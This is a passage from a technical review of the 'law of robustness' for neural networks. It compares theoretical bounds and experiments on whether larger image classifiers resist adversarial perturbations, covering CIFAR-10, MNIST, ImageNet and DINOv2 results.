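where c is a constant. In high dimensions, a smooth function is therefore nearly constant almost everywhere. With 3,072 inputs and L and c both equal to 1, it differs from its average by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. Gaussian data have this property, as do points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube.

The average of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, +1 and −1. Leaving out constants, f equals that label at a random input with probability at most exp(−d/L²). About half of the n examples have that label, so the chance that f fits them all is roughly exp(−nd/L²).

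A model can represent many functions, and only one of them has to fit. Round each parameter to one of K values, so that the model can represent K^p functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is then at most

exp(p log K − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless p log K is at least about nd/L². Dropping the logarithm and solving for L gives √(nd/p).

The rounding step also assumes that the function changes smoothly with the parameters, so that rounding them hardly alters it, and that the parameters' size grows no faster than a power of n and d. Without this size limit, the number of rounded values could be unlimited. A single parameter could then act as an index into a list of all smooth functions, and the law would fail. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one such parameter that fits at least three quarters of a set of random labels, while its Lipschitz constant stays far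 below the law's lower bound when n is very large.

The remaining assumption is that the labels are noisy. If they followed a simple smooth rule exactly, a small smooth model could fit them perfectly. Noise has no pattern, so a model can only fit it by memorising individual examples.

### The floor for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and treats the task as separating two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An image with a score of 1 is then at least 1/L from the decision boundary. The last column gives this distance when L equals the floor.

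| Parameters | Floor on the Lipschitz constant | Guaranteed distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.4 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 100 million | 1.2 | 0.81 |

Each image has length 1, so smoothness can protect a model with one million parameters only against changes of up to about 8 percent of the image's length. With 100 million parameters, the limit is ten times as large.

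These figures are a better guide to how the floor changes with size than to its actual value. Other work on the law cites an estimate that 3.3 percent of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. At that rate, with labels of +1 and −1, σ is about 0.36. The factor η/σ can't exceed σ, so it cuts the floor for one million parameters from 12.4 to at most 4.4. The constants in the proof also make the theorem hard to apply to real datasets. If the inputs come from a mixture of ten distributions, one per class, and the error is 0.1 below the noise level, the formal statement needs about 74 million images to hold with 95 percent probability.

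The choice of d matters even more. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so real images vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixel count suggests. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, nd would be only 1.5 million, and a model with one million parameters would have a floor of 1.2.

### MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the adversarially trained digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they call "highly speculative". The classifiers used MNIST, a standard training set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Their robust accuracy rose sharply from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 percent at around three million.

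Setting d to 784, the number of pixels, would give a threshold of 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke instead assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a range of roughly one to ten million. This range is closer to the sizes at which the networks became robust than the 60,000 given by the older rule of one parameter per example, but it is wide because the effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten.

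For ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, they suppose that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of values. The law then predicts that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to one billion. They suggest that this gap may explain why nobody had built a good robust ImageNet model. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. If that estimate is the right one for the law, the predicted size is only 560 million parameters, and networks that large already existed. Researchers can't test the prediction for ImageNet until they know which dimension to use.

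The law also concerns training error and L2 distance, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on attacked test images with an L-infinity budget. The noise level in a dataset of clearly written digits is debatable. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively set it at the error rate of good models without any attack, which is a few percent.

### Size is necessary but may not be enough

The law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant but no upper bound, so a network with a billion parameters could fit CIFAR-10 and still have a constant of 1,000. A smooth solution may exist when the network has enough parameters, but training won't necessarily find it.

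A high Lipschitz constant doesn't show that most images are easy to attack, either. The constant depends only on the function's steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A small model could in principle fit the noise with narrow spikes around the training images and be almost flat everywhere else.

Developers can also avoid the floor by stopping training when the error reaches the noise level, before the model memorises the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks. The law still applies to compressed networks. For a network with only s nonzero weights, s replaces p in the law, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the network came from pruning a much larger one. Training a small network to imitate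 a large one changes the floor by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size.

The law also gives little basis for choosing between adding width and adding depth. For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke derive a floor of √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour depth, but the factor D nearly disappears if no layer can amplify its input by much. Many training methods encourage this condition.

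### Relaxing the assumptions

Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops that assumption and allows any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then falls by a factor of √d, to √(n/p). For CIFAR-10, the bound is 0.22 at one million parameters, which is too low to be informative because a function that separates nearby points with opposite labels already needs a larger constant.

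Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and note that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. But a bound that holds for every distribution must hold for the easiest ones too, so a weak bound isn't evidence that photographs are easy to fit smoothly.

They also prove a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the steepness of any model that fits n noisily labeled training points in d dimensions, whatever the model's size. If n is large enough compared with d, some points with conflicting labels must lie close together, so any function that fits them must be steep. Ignoring constants, the bound is 8.7 for 50,000 points in five dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions. For images, it would matter only if the effective dimension were very low.

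Some distributions fall between these cases because large deviations of a smooth function are rare, but less rare than isoperimetry requires. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves that the same floor holds under this weaker condition when the model's complexity, which is roughly p, is at most 61 times n. For much more complex models, the guaranteed floor shrinks by a further factor of about √(n/p), and for some distributions the actual floor shrinks too. For CIFAR-10, 61 times n is about three million, so a model with one million parameters keeps its floor of 12.4 if its complexity equals its parameter count. At 100 million parameters, with all constants set to 1, the extra factor would reduce the floor from 1.2 to about 0.03.

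*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weights for two-layer networks whose activation function consists of straight pieces, such as ReLU. Each ReLU neuron folds the network's output along one flat surface in the input space. Folds on different surfaces can't cancel each other, so a network with huge weights can be smooth only if those weights belong to folds on the same surface. A network with ordinary weights could then compute the same function. The resulting floor is √(n/m) for m neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, as the original conjecture proposed.

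In a version of this result, Shmalo replaces the number of neurons with the number of distinct folds in the trained function. A network whose 10,000 neurons produce only 100 folds has the same floor as a network with about 100 neurons. Redundant parameters therefore don't make a smooth fit possible, and for these networks effective complexity matters more than parameter count.

Another weakness of the law is that rescaling a model's scores changes their Lipschitz constant without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. It proves that a classifier which fits noisy data has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n and d is large. For CIFAR-10 and one million parameters this is 0.08, the same number as in the table, but this bound applies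 to the average over images, so a model cannot avoid it by confining steep changes in its scores to a few narrow spikes.

The proof covers models with finitely many parameter settings, such as networks that store their weights at low precision, and still assumes isoperimetry. For continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law using the gap between class scores, adjusted for how fast the scores change. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures increased with network width.

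### From the training set to new images

Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between their law and robustness on new data as a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two with a short argument. Let R be a model's average squared error on clean training data, and let an attacker move each input by a distance of up to ρ. The model's output then changes by at most Lρ, so its error on attacked training data is at most

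(√R + Lρ)²

No model can have an expected squared error below the noise level σ² on new data. A smooth model that has memorised noise must therefore have a higher error under attack on new data than on its training data. For example, with σ² = 0.13, training error R = 0.01, Lipschitz constant L = 1.2 and attack radius ρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.05 on the training data but at least 0.13 on new data. If L is 12, the upper bound on the training data rises to 1.69, which is above 0.13, so the argument no longer establishes a gap.

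More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from this gap. For the whole class of smooth functions, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For only those functions with low error under attack, it also depends on ρ and on how low that error is. Neither bound includes the parameter count p. Including it would require a further assumption such as isoperimetry, so the theory still doesn't show in general that larger models are more robust on new images.

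### Does training find the smooth solution?

Random-features models provide a simple test. They are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden neurons into an output. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, calculated which solution training reaches in such a model. They measured its sensitivity at a new input z as

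‖z‖ × ‖∇f(z)‖

Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when the perturbation is measured as a share of the input's length. A robust model's sensitivity stays bounded as the data and the number of inputs grow.

For common activation functions such as tanh, the sensitivity of the random-features model grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training points, n, however many neurons the model has. The proof requires n to be well below d^1.5, where d is the input dimension, and the model to have many more neurons than either n or d. With these activation functions, the model isn't robust even when it has far more than nd parameters. In simulations, its sensitivity levelled off as the number of neurons grew, but kept falling with the activation function x², whose slope averages zero over Gaussian inputs.

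Bombari and colleagues got the opposite result for the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates a wide network whose weights hardly move during training. The NTK treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in the weights. If the activation function is even, meaning that it gives the same output for x and −x, the trained model's sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound in the universal law, so for this model having enough parameters is sufficient for low sensitivity, as well as necessary.

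The positive result holds only under narrow conditions. It requires an even activation function, which rules out ReLU, GELU and tanh. The tanh version levelled off at a sensitivity about ten times that of the x² version. The proof also requires the number of neurons to grow no faster than the number of input dimensions, and the matching bound requires the number of training points to grow no faster than the number of neurons. Together, these conditions keep the number of training points from growing faster than the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many training images as input dimensions, and MNIST has 77 times as many.

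### Training towards a fragile network

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that training all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network can produce a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data.

A small example shows how this can happen. Take 784 training images of 784 pixels, where image i has a value of 28 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. Half of the images are labeled +1 and the other half −1. Both of the following networks have one neuron per image and give every image a score equal to its label.

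In the robust network, each neuron responds only when its pixel rises above 14, and its output reaches 1 when the pixel reaches 28. Flipping an image's label requires a perturbation with an L2 length of at least 14. In the fragile network, each neuron responds as soon as its pixel rises above 0, and its output also reaches 1 at 28. An attacker can flip the label of a +1 image by raising each of the 392 pixels that belong to the −1 images by 0.14. Each corresponding neuron lowers the score by 0.005, and together they lower it by 2, from 1 to −1. This perturbation has an L2 length of 2.8. It has no effect on the robust network, because none of the raised pixels gets near 14.

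The fragile network has smaller weights, since its first-layer weights are half the size and it needs no thresholds. Weight size matters because earlier work had shown that if training with a standard classification loss continues long enough, the weights approach a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Solving this problem gives a linear classifier the wide margin of an SVM, but small weights in a two-layer network don't guarantee that the decision boundary is far from the images.

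Vardi and colleagues prove that every such stationary point is fragile if the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and there aren't too many of them. For inputs of length √d, a perturbation of order √(d/n) flips the label of any training example, while a robust network would require one of order √d. The same perturbation, either added or subtracted, works for every example. The robust network in their proof has one neuron per example and so about nd parameters, which matches the universal law. Training moves towards a fragile solution even though this smooth one exists at the predicted size.

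The theorem holds for every width, and the experiments match it. Networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons, trained on as many random examples as inputs, all needed almost the same perturbation. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, nd is one million and the widest network has about eight million parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't explain its fragility.

For random data, the theorem covers only up to about √d training examples, or 28 for images with 784 pixels. In further experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, a single short perturbation still flipped every example on the margin, and these made up at least 92 percent of the training set. But the inputs and labels were random, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much further than developers normally go. The proof also covers only training examples, though Vardi and colleagues expect robustness on new inputs to be harder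 to achieve.

### Width, depth and the starting weights

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) separate the effects of width and depth. They measure how much a small random perturbation changes the output on average. For a network with one output, this average change is proportional to the average length of the gradient, so it describes typical inputs, unlike the Lipschitz constant.

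Consider a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs, o outputs, D layers and m neurons per hidden layer. He initialisation, a common way to choose the random starting weights, gives them a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. If the weights then stay close to where they started, known as lazy training, the sensitivity per unit of perturbation is at most of order

√(D³m/d) × exp(−m/D³) + √(o/d)

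As width grows, the bound first rises because of the square root, then falls because of the exponential until only the constant second term is left. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives a peak at m = D³/2, which is 32 neurons for four layers and 500 for ten, though these numbers are rough because the constants are unknown. More width can therefore hurt robustness in small networks and help it in larger ones. An earlier bound by Boxi Wu and colleagues keeps growing with the square root of width.

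A rising upper bound doesn't prove that sensitivity itself rises. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 neurons per layer on MNIST. At every depth, sensitivity first rose with width and then fell.

The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. With He initialisation, the bound grows as a power of the number of layers. LeCun initialisation uses half the variance for the starting weights, and each extra layer multiplies the bound by 0.71, so eight extra layers reduce it to a sixteenth. Experiments with the two schemes showed the same trends. Some of the apparent benefit of LeCun initialisation may only reflect smaller scores, though, because the signal also shrinks from layer to layer. Deep networks that start this way are also hard to train.

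Networks whose weights change a lot during training are much harder to analyse. Zhu and colleagues could analyse only the early stage of training, for two-layer networks with very small starting weights. In that setting, sensitivity fell as width increased, with no initial rise.

### When adversarial training meets too many parameters

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) found a clearer case in which extra parameters hurt. They analysed random-features models trained on attacked inputs and derived an exact formula for the average squared error on attacked test data. The formula applies when the numbers of parameters, training examples and input dimensions are all large and grow in proportion.

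The task is to predict a linear function of Gaussian inputs from noisy labels. Without an attacker, error rises until there is about one parameter per example and then falls, reaching its minimum when the model is infinitely large. With an attacker, the best size is often finite and can be smaller than the number of examples. For an L2 budget of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per input dimension, error under attack rises with parameter count over the entire range in one of the noise settings. Simulations with 100 input dimensions and 300 examples closely matched the theory.

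Results for large budgets are less informative. At a budget of 1 or more, the trained model does worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero. But the correct function in this task has a slope of 1, so an attacker with a budget of 1 can shift its output by as much as the signal typically varies. With a noise variance of 0.5, even the correct function would have an average squared error of 2.63 under that attack, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero. At a budget of 0.1, the correct function's error is only 0.62, so the harm from extra parameters at that budget can't be explained by the task being impossible.

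### Why the theorems disagree

The results differ in what training adjusts and how each paper measures robustness:

| Setting | Measure of robustness | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Any model that fits the noise | Slope at the steepest point | The lowest possible slope falls as 1/√p |
| Random features, tanh | Slope at a new input | The model isn't robust at any size |
| NTK, even activation | Slope at a new input | The slope falls as 1/√p |
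| Two-layer ReLU network, very long training | Distance to the boundary from training examples | Little or none |
| Deep ReLU network, lazy training | Average slope | The slope rises with width, then falls |
| Random features, adversarial training | Error on attacked test data | Error often rises |

The biggest difference is that the universal law applies only to models that fit the noise. A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero and needs only one parameter, but it doesn't fit the data. Adversarial training can likewise accept some error on clean training data in exchange for a smoother function. Hassani and Javanmard argue that fitting every training point may not help robustness, and that a smaller model that leaves some noise unfitted can have a lower Lipschitz constant. Their result is consistent with the law because the law doesn't restrict the small models that do well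 in their analysis.

The number of parameters needed also depends on the size of the attack relative to the input. Bubeck and Sellke scale inputs to a length of about 1, while Hassani and Javanmard use inputs of length about √d. At the second scale, the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes √(n/p), so roughly n parameters are enough for a constant of 1. An attack with a fixed L2 budget then changes the input by only about 1/√d of its length. By contrast, an attack that can change every pixel by 3 percent can change the image by the same share of its length at any resolution. Defending against this attack by smoothness alone takes about nd parameters if the model also fits the noise.

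The other results concern which function training picks. Bombari and colleagues and Vardi and colleagues both study data with few examples relative to the input dimension, and their models have enough parameters for a smooth fit. Bombari and colleagues' NTK model with an even activation reaches a smooth fit, but Vardi and colleagues' fully trained ReLU network doesn't. The two settings differ in both the activation function and how far the weights move, so these proofs can't show which difference causes the fragility. They show that parameter count alone can't predict how robust an undefended network will be.

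## Are larger networks harder to fool without a defence?

Ordinary training rewards a network only for classifying clean images correctly. In theory, extra parameters could make such a network more robust, less robust or neither, depending on the assumptions. The most direct test is to train one design at several widths in the same way and attack every version.

Gupta and colleagues did this with a fully connected network and a CNN for MNIST digits, and a ResNet for CIFAR-10 photographs. They made ten versions of each by widening the layers. The smallest had too few parameters to fit the training images exactly, and the largest had far more than needed to do so. They trained the networks on small sets of 3,000 digits and 20,000 photographs.

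They ran PGD on every network at five L2 budgets. The largest was 3.0 for the CNN, 1.5 for the fully connected network and 0.30 for the ResNet. Spread evenly over an image, these budgets change each value by about 27, 14 and 1.4 grey levels. The ResNet's budgets, used on photographs, are much smaller than the usual limit of 8/255 per value, which allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image.

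In all three designs, wide networks made clearly fewer errors under attack than narrow ones. The benefit continued at widths where clean accuracy had stopped improving, so better classification alone doesn't explain it.

The result may not carry over to modern networks. By the rough rule of one parameter per example, a network needs about 3,000 parameters to fit these digits and 20,000 to fit the photographs. The experiment compares networks below and above these thresholds, whereas networks with 25 million and 300 million parameters are both far above them.

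### Did failed attacks cause the disagreement?

Earlier papers had disagreed about whether large networks are more robust, and Gupta and colleagues suspected that failed attacks explained the disagreement. The papers that found large networks more robust had relied on PGD without checking whether it worked. PGD can fail because the loss gives it no useful direction, or because of a fault in the attack code. Pintor and colleagues describe a simple code fault in which PGD finds an adversarial example partway through its run but continues and returns a final image that the network classifies correctly. They found this fault in the PGD implementations of four widely used software libraries, and one of their six indicators flags any run in which it happens.

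None of the six indicators flagged a problem in Gupta and colleagues' tests, and AutoAttack showed the same trend as PGD. This agreement is useful because AutoAttack sets its own step sizes, whereas the PGD settings were restrictive. With 100 steps of 0.001, PGD can change each pixel by at most 0.1, which limits the L2 distance on a digit to 2.8, slightly less than the largest CNN budget.

In these checks, large networks kept their advantage against working attacks. This makes the finding more credible and counts against the suspected explanation that failed attacks had made large networks look robust.

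The papers more likely disagree because they measured different things. On the other side of the debate, Gupta and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Fu and Chen of how sensitive a network's output is to small input changes, and work by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues on whether large networks rely more on misleading cues such as the background of a photograph. A network could do badly on either measure without an attacker being able to change more of its answers.

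### The replication study

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, set out to replicate the size experiments of Mądry and colleagues, who had trained networks of several sizes with and without attacked images. Borji trained only on unattacked images, so the results apply to undefended networks.

Borji studied 26 small CNNs with roughly 10,000 to one million parameters, training each one five times on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (a set of clothing pictures), then attacking it with FGSM and 20-step PGD. Performance rose with parameter count on all three datasets, but the gains levelled off at larger sizes, and some large networks were less robust than smaller ones.

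"Performance" here is the average of clean and robust accuracy, so it can rise even when robust accuracy doesn't. Suppose a small network has 60 percent clean accuracy and 20 percent robust accuracy, and a large one has 80 and 20 percent. The average rises from 40 to 50 percent, although both networks are equally accurate under attack.

Borji therefore divided each network's results by its clean accuracy. In the invented example, the small network scores 0.67 and the large one 0.63, so the correction can reverse a ranking. In the real data, the upward trend remained but became weaker, so some of the apparent benefit of size came from higher clean accuracy.

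The attack was also fairly weak, because twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 0.16, about half the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues use for digits. The networks differed in the size and spacing of their filters as well as in the number of filters and neurons, so parameter count wasn't the only thing that changed. The study supports the finding of Gupta and colleagues, whose controlled comparison is better evidence.

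### Effective dimensionality

If wider networks are more robust, it may be because they learn a smoother function, not because of the parameters themselves. In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) tested effective dimensionality, one measure of effective complexity, which estimates how many of a network's parameters, or combinations of parameters, are determined by the data.

The calculation starts from the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the loss curves when the parameters change. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on give the curvature in separate directions. For a chosen constant z, the effective dimensionality is

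N = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …

A direction with strong curvature adds almost 1 to the sum, and a nearly flat direction adds almost nothing. With z = 1, a network with four parameters and eigenvalues of 99, 9, 1 and 0.01 has an effective dimensionality of 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.01, or 2.4.

Khachaturov and Mullins measured the effective dimensionality of several families of CNN on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. In most families, larger networks had lower effective dimensionality. Size made no clear difference for ResNets on ImageNet or for VGG networks on the two CIFAR datasets.

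They then attacked the networks with PGD and AutoAttack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Within a family, larger networks tended to keep a higher share of their accuracy, though sometimes only marginally. Across families, parameter count had little relation to robustness. Effective dimensionality was more closely related, and networks with lower values were generally more robust whatever their family. VGG networks were again an exception, as some became more robust under PGD as effective dimensionality rose.

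Two details of the testing weaken this evidence. When Khachaturov and Mullins tested with AutoAttack, they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. AutoAttack only has to push the right class out of first place, so it can succeed on an image that still counts as correct. They also ran their attacks with Torchattacks, one of the four libraries in which Pintor and colleagues had found the PGD fault. If the version they used still had the fault, some of the PGD accuracies are too high.

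The results also don't show that low effective dimensionality causes robustness, as Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge. Effective dimensionality measures sensitivity to changes in the parameters, while an attacker changes the input. In most families it fell as size grew, so within those families its effect can't be separated from that of parameter count. The comparison across families is more informative because parameter count fails as a predictor there, while effective dimensionality still works reasonably well.

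### Three sizes of a foundation model

A vision foundation model is a large network that developers train once on a huge image collection and then reuse for many tasks. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of one such model, DINOv2. The task was to retrieve photographs of the same Oxford landmark shown in a query photograph. The model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system ranks photographs by how similar their lists are to the query's. The attack changes an image so that its list differs as much as possible from the clean version's.

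Belousov and colleagues tried three attacks with an L-infinity budget of 3/255 and 50 steps. The attacks were PGD, MI-FGSM (PGD with momentum) and SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 percent when every matching photograph ranks ahead of every non-matching one.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
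|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 84.46% | 0.46% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 88.17% | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.87% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 88.91% | 0.46% | 0.65% | 1.56% |

Larger models retrieved clean images better, but no model scored above 1.6 percent under any attack. The identical PGD scores suggest that the attack reduced them to the lowest possible score. If 50 of 5,000 photographs match a query and the system ranks all 50 last, the average precision is still about 0.5 percent.

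An attack with a large budget can hide a real difference in robustness. Suppose fooling a small network takes a perturbation of 0.3 grey levels on every image, and fooling a large one takes 0.6. At a budget of 0.5 levels, the attack fools the small network on every image and the large one on none. At 3 levels (3/255), it fools both on every image, although the large network still needs twice the perturbation. The DINOv2 test therefore shows that size didn't protect these models at 3/255, but not that all three are equally easy to fool at smaller budgets.

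The models' scores can differ again when the attack is weaker. Belousov and colleagues also tested dithering, which destroys much of the perturbation by rounding each colour value to one of a few levels and spreading the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. With three levels, retrieval scores under SIA were 72.0 percent for the smallest model, 82.8 percent for the middle one and 88.9 percent for the largest.

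But the attacks in this size comparison ignored the dithering, so they weren't white-box attacks on the complete system. When Belousov and colleagues let the attacker know about the dithering, the smallest model's score fell from 72.0 to 67.6 percent. The ranking under the weaker attack shows which models cope best with damaged perturbations and dithered images. It may differ from a ranking by the smallest perturbation needed to fool each model.

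They also tested a bigger system, PaliGemma, which has about three billion parameters and answers questions about images. On questions that call for neither a number nor a yes or no, its accuracy fell from 77.1 to 51.8 percent under PGD and to 32.7 percent under SIA. It kept far more of its performance than DINOv2 did in retrieval. That may not mean it is harder to fool, because the attack only distorted the output of its image encoder. An attack designed to produce wrong answers might have done much more damage.

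### A formula for damaged and unusual images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report a much stronger effect of size. They tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the average attack success rate, in percent:

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the predicted rate by 13.39 percentage points. The formula gives 141.18 − 99.06, or 42.1 percent, for 25 million parameters (logarithm 7.398) and 141.18 − 121.06, or 20.1 percent, for 1.1 billion (logarithm 9.041). The predicted rate is therefore about half as high for a model 44 times as large.

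The formula can't hold at every size, because it falls below zero above about 35 billion parameters. Larger models had also usually trained on more images, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a second formula that included both parameter count and dataset size. Parameter count kept most of its effect, at 12.53 points per tenfold increase, while the effect of dataset size fell to 0.46 points.

The fit doesn't measure white-box vulnerability, however. The average gives equal weight to six categories of test, two of which use masks:

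- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- two families of geometric masks laid over the photograph;
- objects cut out of photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds;
- corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects;
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of familiar objects.

These tests measure how often a model errs on damaged or unusual images. None of them computes a gradient or searches for the change that would most reduce a particular model's accuracy. A deliberate perturbation usually causes far more errors than random noise of the same size, so a model can cope well with random changes and still be easy to attack.

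The DINOv2 models show how the two kinds of test can give different results. Zimmerli and colleagues' formula predicts a rate 15 points lower for the 300-million-parameter version than for the smallest one. In Belousov and colleagues' white-box retrieval test, PGD reduced both to 0.46 percent. The tasks differ, but the formula gives no reason to expect that result. Zimmerli and colleagues call for gradient-based attacks to check whether the trend holds.

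Even for damaged images, parameter count leaves a lot unexplained. Four of the models use the same size of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Each has about 428 million parameters, but they were trained on different data, and their average rates ranged from 18.5 to 27.1 percent. With one mask at its heaviest setting, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 26.2 percent of images correctly. After Zimmerli and colleagues trained it further on photographs with masks, it classified 87.2 percent correctly, with no extra parameters.

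The direction of the trend is also uncertain. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that larger DINOv2 models were more robust to ordinary image changes than smaller ones, but larger CLIP models were generally less robust. Its robustness measure differs from attack success rate, so the results don't directly contradict the formula, but they are another reason not to treat the formula as a law.

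### Two kinds of spectral score

Other researchers have found no benefit from size, but their scores also need careful interpretation. In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) score a model by the image frequencies it relies on. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies carry fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise that affects all frequencies equally obscures fine texture first. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that models relying on low frequencies are more robust.

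To compute the score, they divide the frequencies into eight bands and filter 200 images in all 256 ways of keeping or removing each band. They credit each band with its average contribution to the model's predictions across these combinations. The score is a weighted sum of the credits, with each band counting 0.75 times as much as the next lower one. They chose 0.75 because the resulting scores best matched other measures of robustness.

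Luo and colleagues conclude from a plot of this score that parameter count doesn't correlate with robustness, although they write in its caption that size does play a role. The study is also a chapter of Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), which therefore adds no independent evidence.

Computing the score involves no attack, but Luo and colleagues compared it with the results of FGSM and PGD at budgets from 0.1 to 0.2, or about 25 to 51 grey levels. They measured how much each attack changed the probability of the correct class. At budgets this large, that probability likely falls close to zero for any undefended network, so the change mostly reflects how confident the network was on the clean image. A less confident network would then look more robust. Luo and colleagues also note that attacks on low frequencies can fool networks, so relying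 on low frequencies doesn't guarantee safety.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) scores robustness using the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of a matrix computed at each image. "Spectral" here does not refer to image frequencies. For networks built from identical components, the score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This would make deeper networks less robust, but this score is also a substitute for an attack. It ranked a DenseNet, a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers, as the least robust of the architectures compared, whereas a direct attack on a different set of networks found a DenseNet the most robust.

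### Small budgets and standard budgets

That attack comes from *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), which compares four undefended networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The L2 budget was 0.25, or about a sixth of a grey level per colour value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
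|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 25.0 million | 83.3% | 57.5% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 79.0% | 45.9% | 58% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 68.9 million | 80.5% | 51.4% | 64% |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 82.5% | 41.4% | 50% |

Wide ResNet-50-2, a ResNet-50 with wider inner layers, kept more of its accuracy under attack than the narrower version, which agrees with Gupta and colleagues' experiments on smaller networks. But the DenseNet kept the most accuracy despite having the fewest parameters, and VGG-16, the largest network, kept the least. Widening the ResNet preserved six more points of accuracy, about half the gap between the DenseNet and the ResNet-50, which are almost the same size.

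An L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change about 24 times as large as the one in this test. A network would keep a similar share of its accuracy under that budget only if its adversarial examples were roughly 24 times as far away, and none of the experiments on width suggests a gain that large.

Extra width therefore makes undefended photograph classifiers modestly harder to fool at budgets of about one grey level or less, provided the design and training stay the same. At budgets of three grey levels (3/255) and above, strong white-box attacks reduce performance to almost zero regardless of size, at least up to the 300 million parameters of the largest DINOv2 model in the retrieval test. Handwritten digits are an exception, since fooling a digit classifier usually takes a larger change to each pixel. Gupta and colleagues found that wide digit classifiers were still more robust at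 budgets equivalent to more than ten grey levels per pixel.

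## Does adversarial training turn size into an advantage?

An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a CNN with 28 layers and about 36 million parameters, correctly classifies 94.8 percent of clean CIFAR-10 photographs but none under AutoAttack at 8/255. After training on attacked images, the same architecture has reached 67.7 percent under the same attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list both results in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers.

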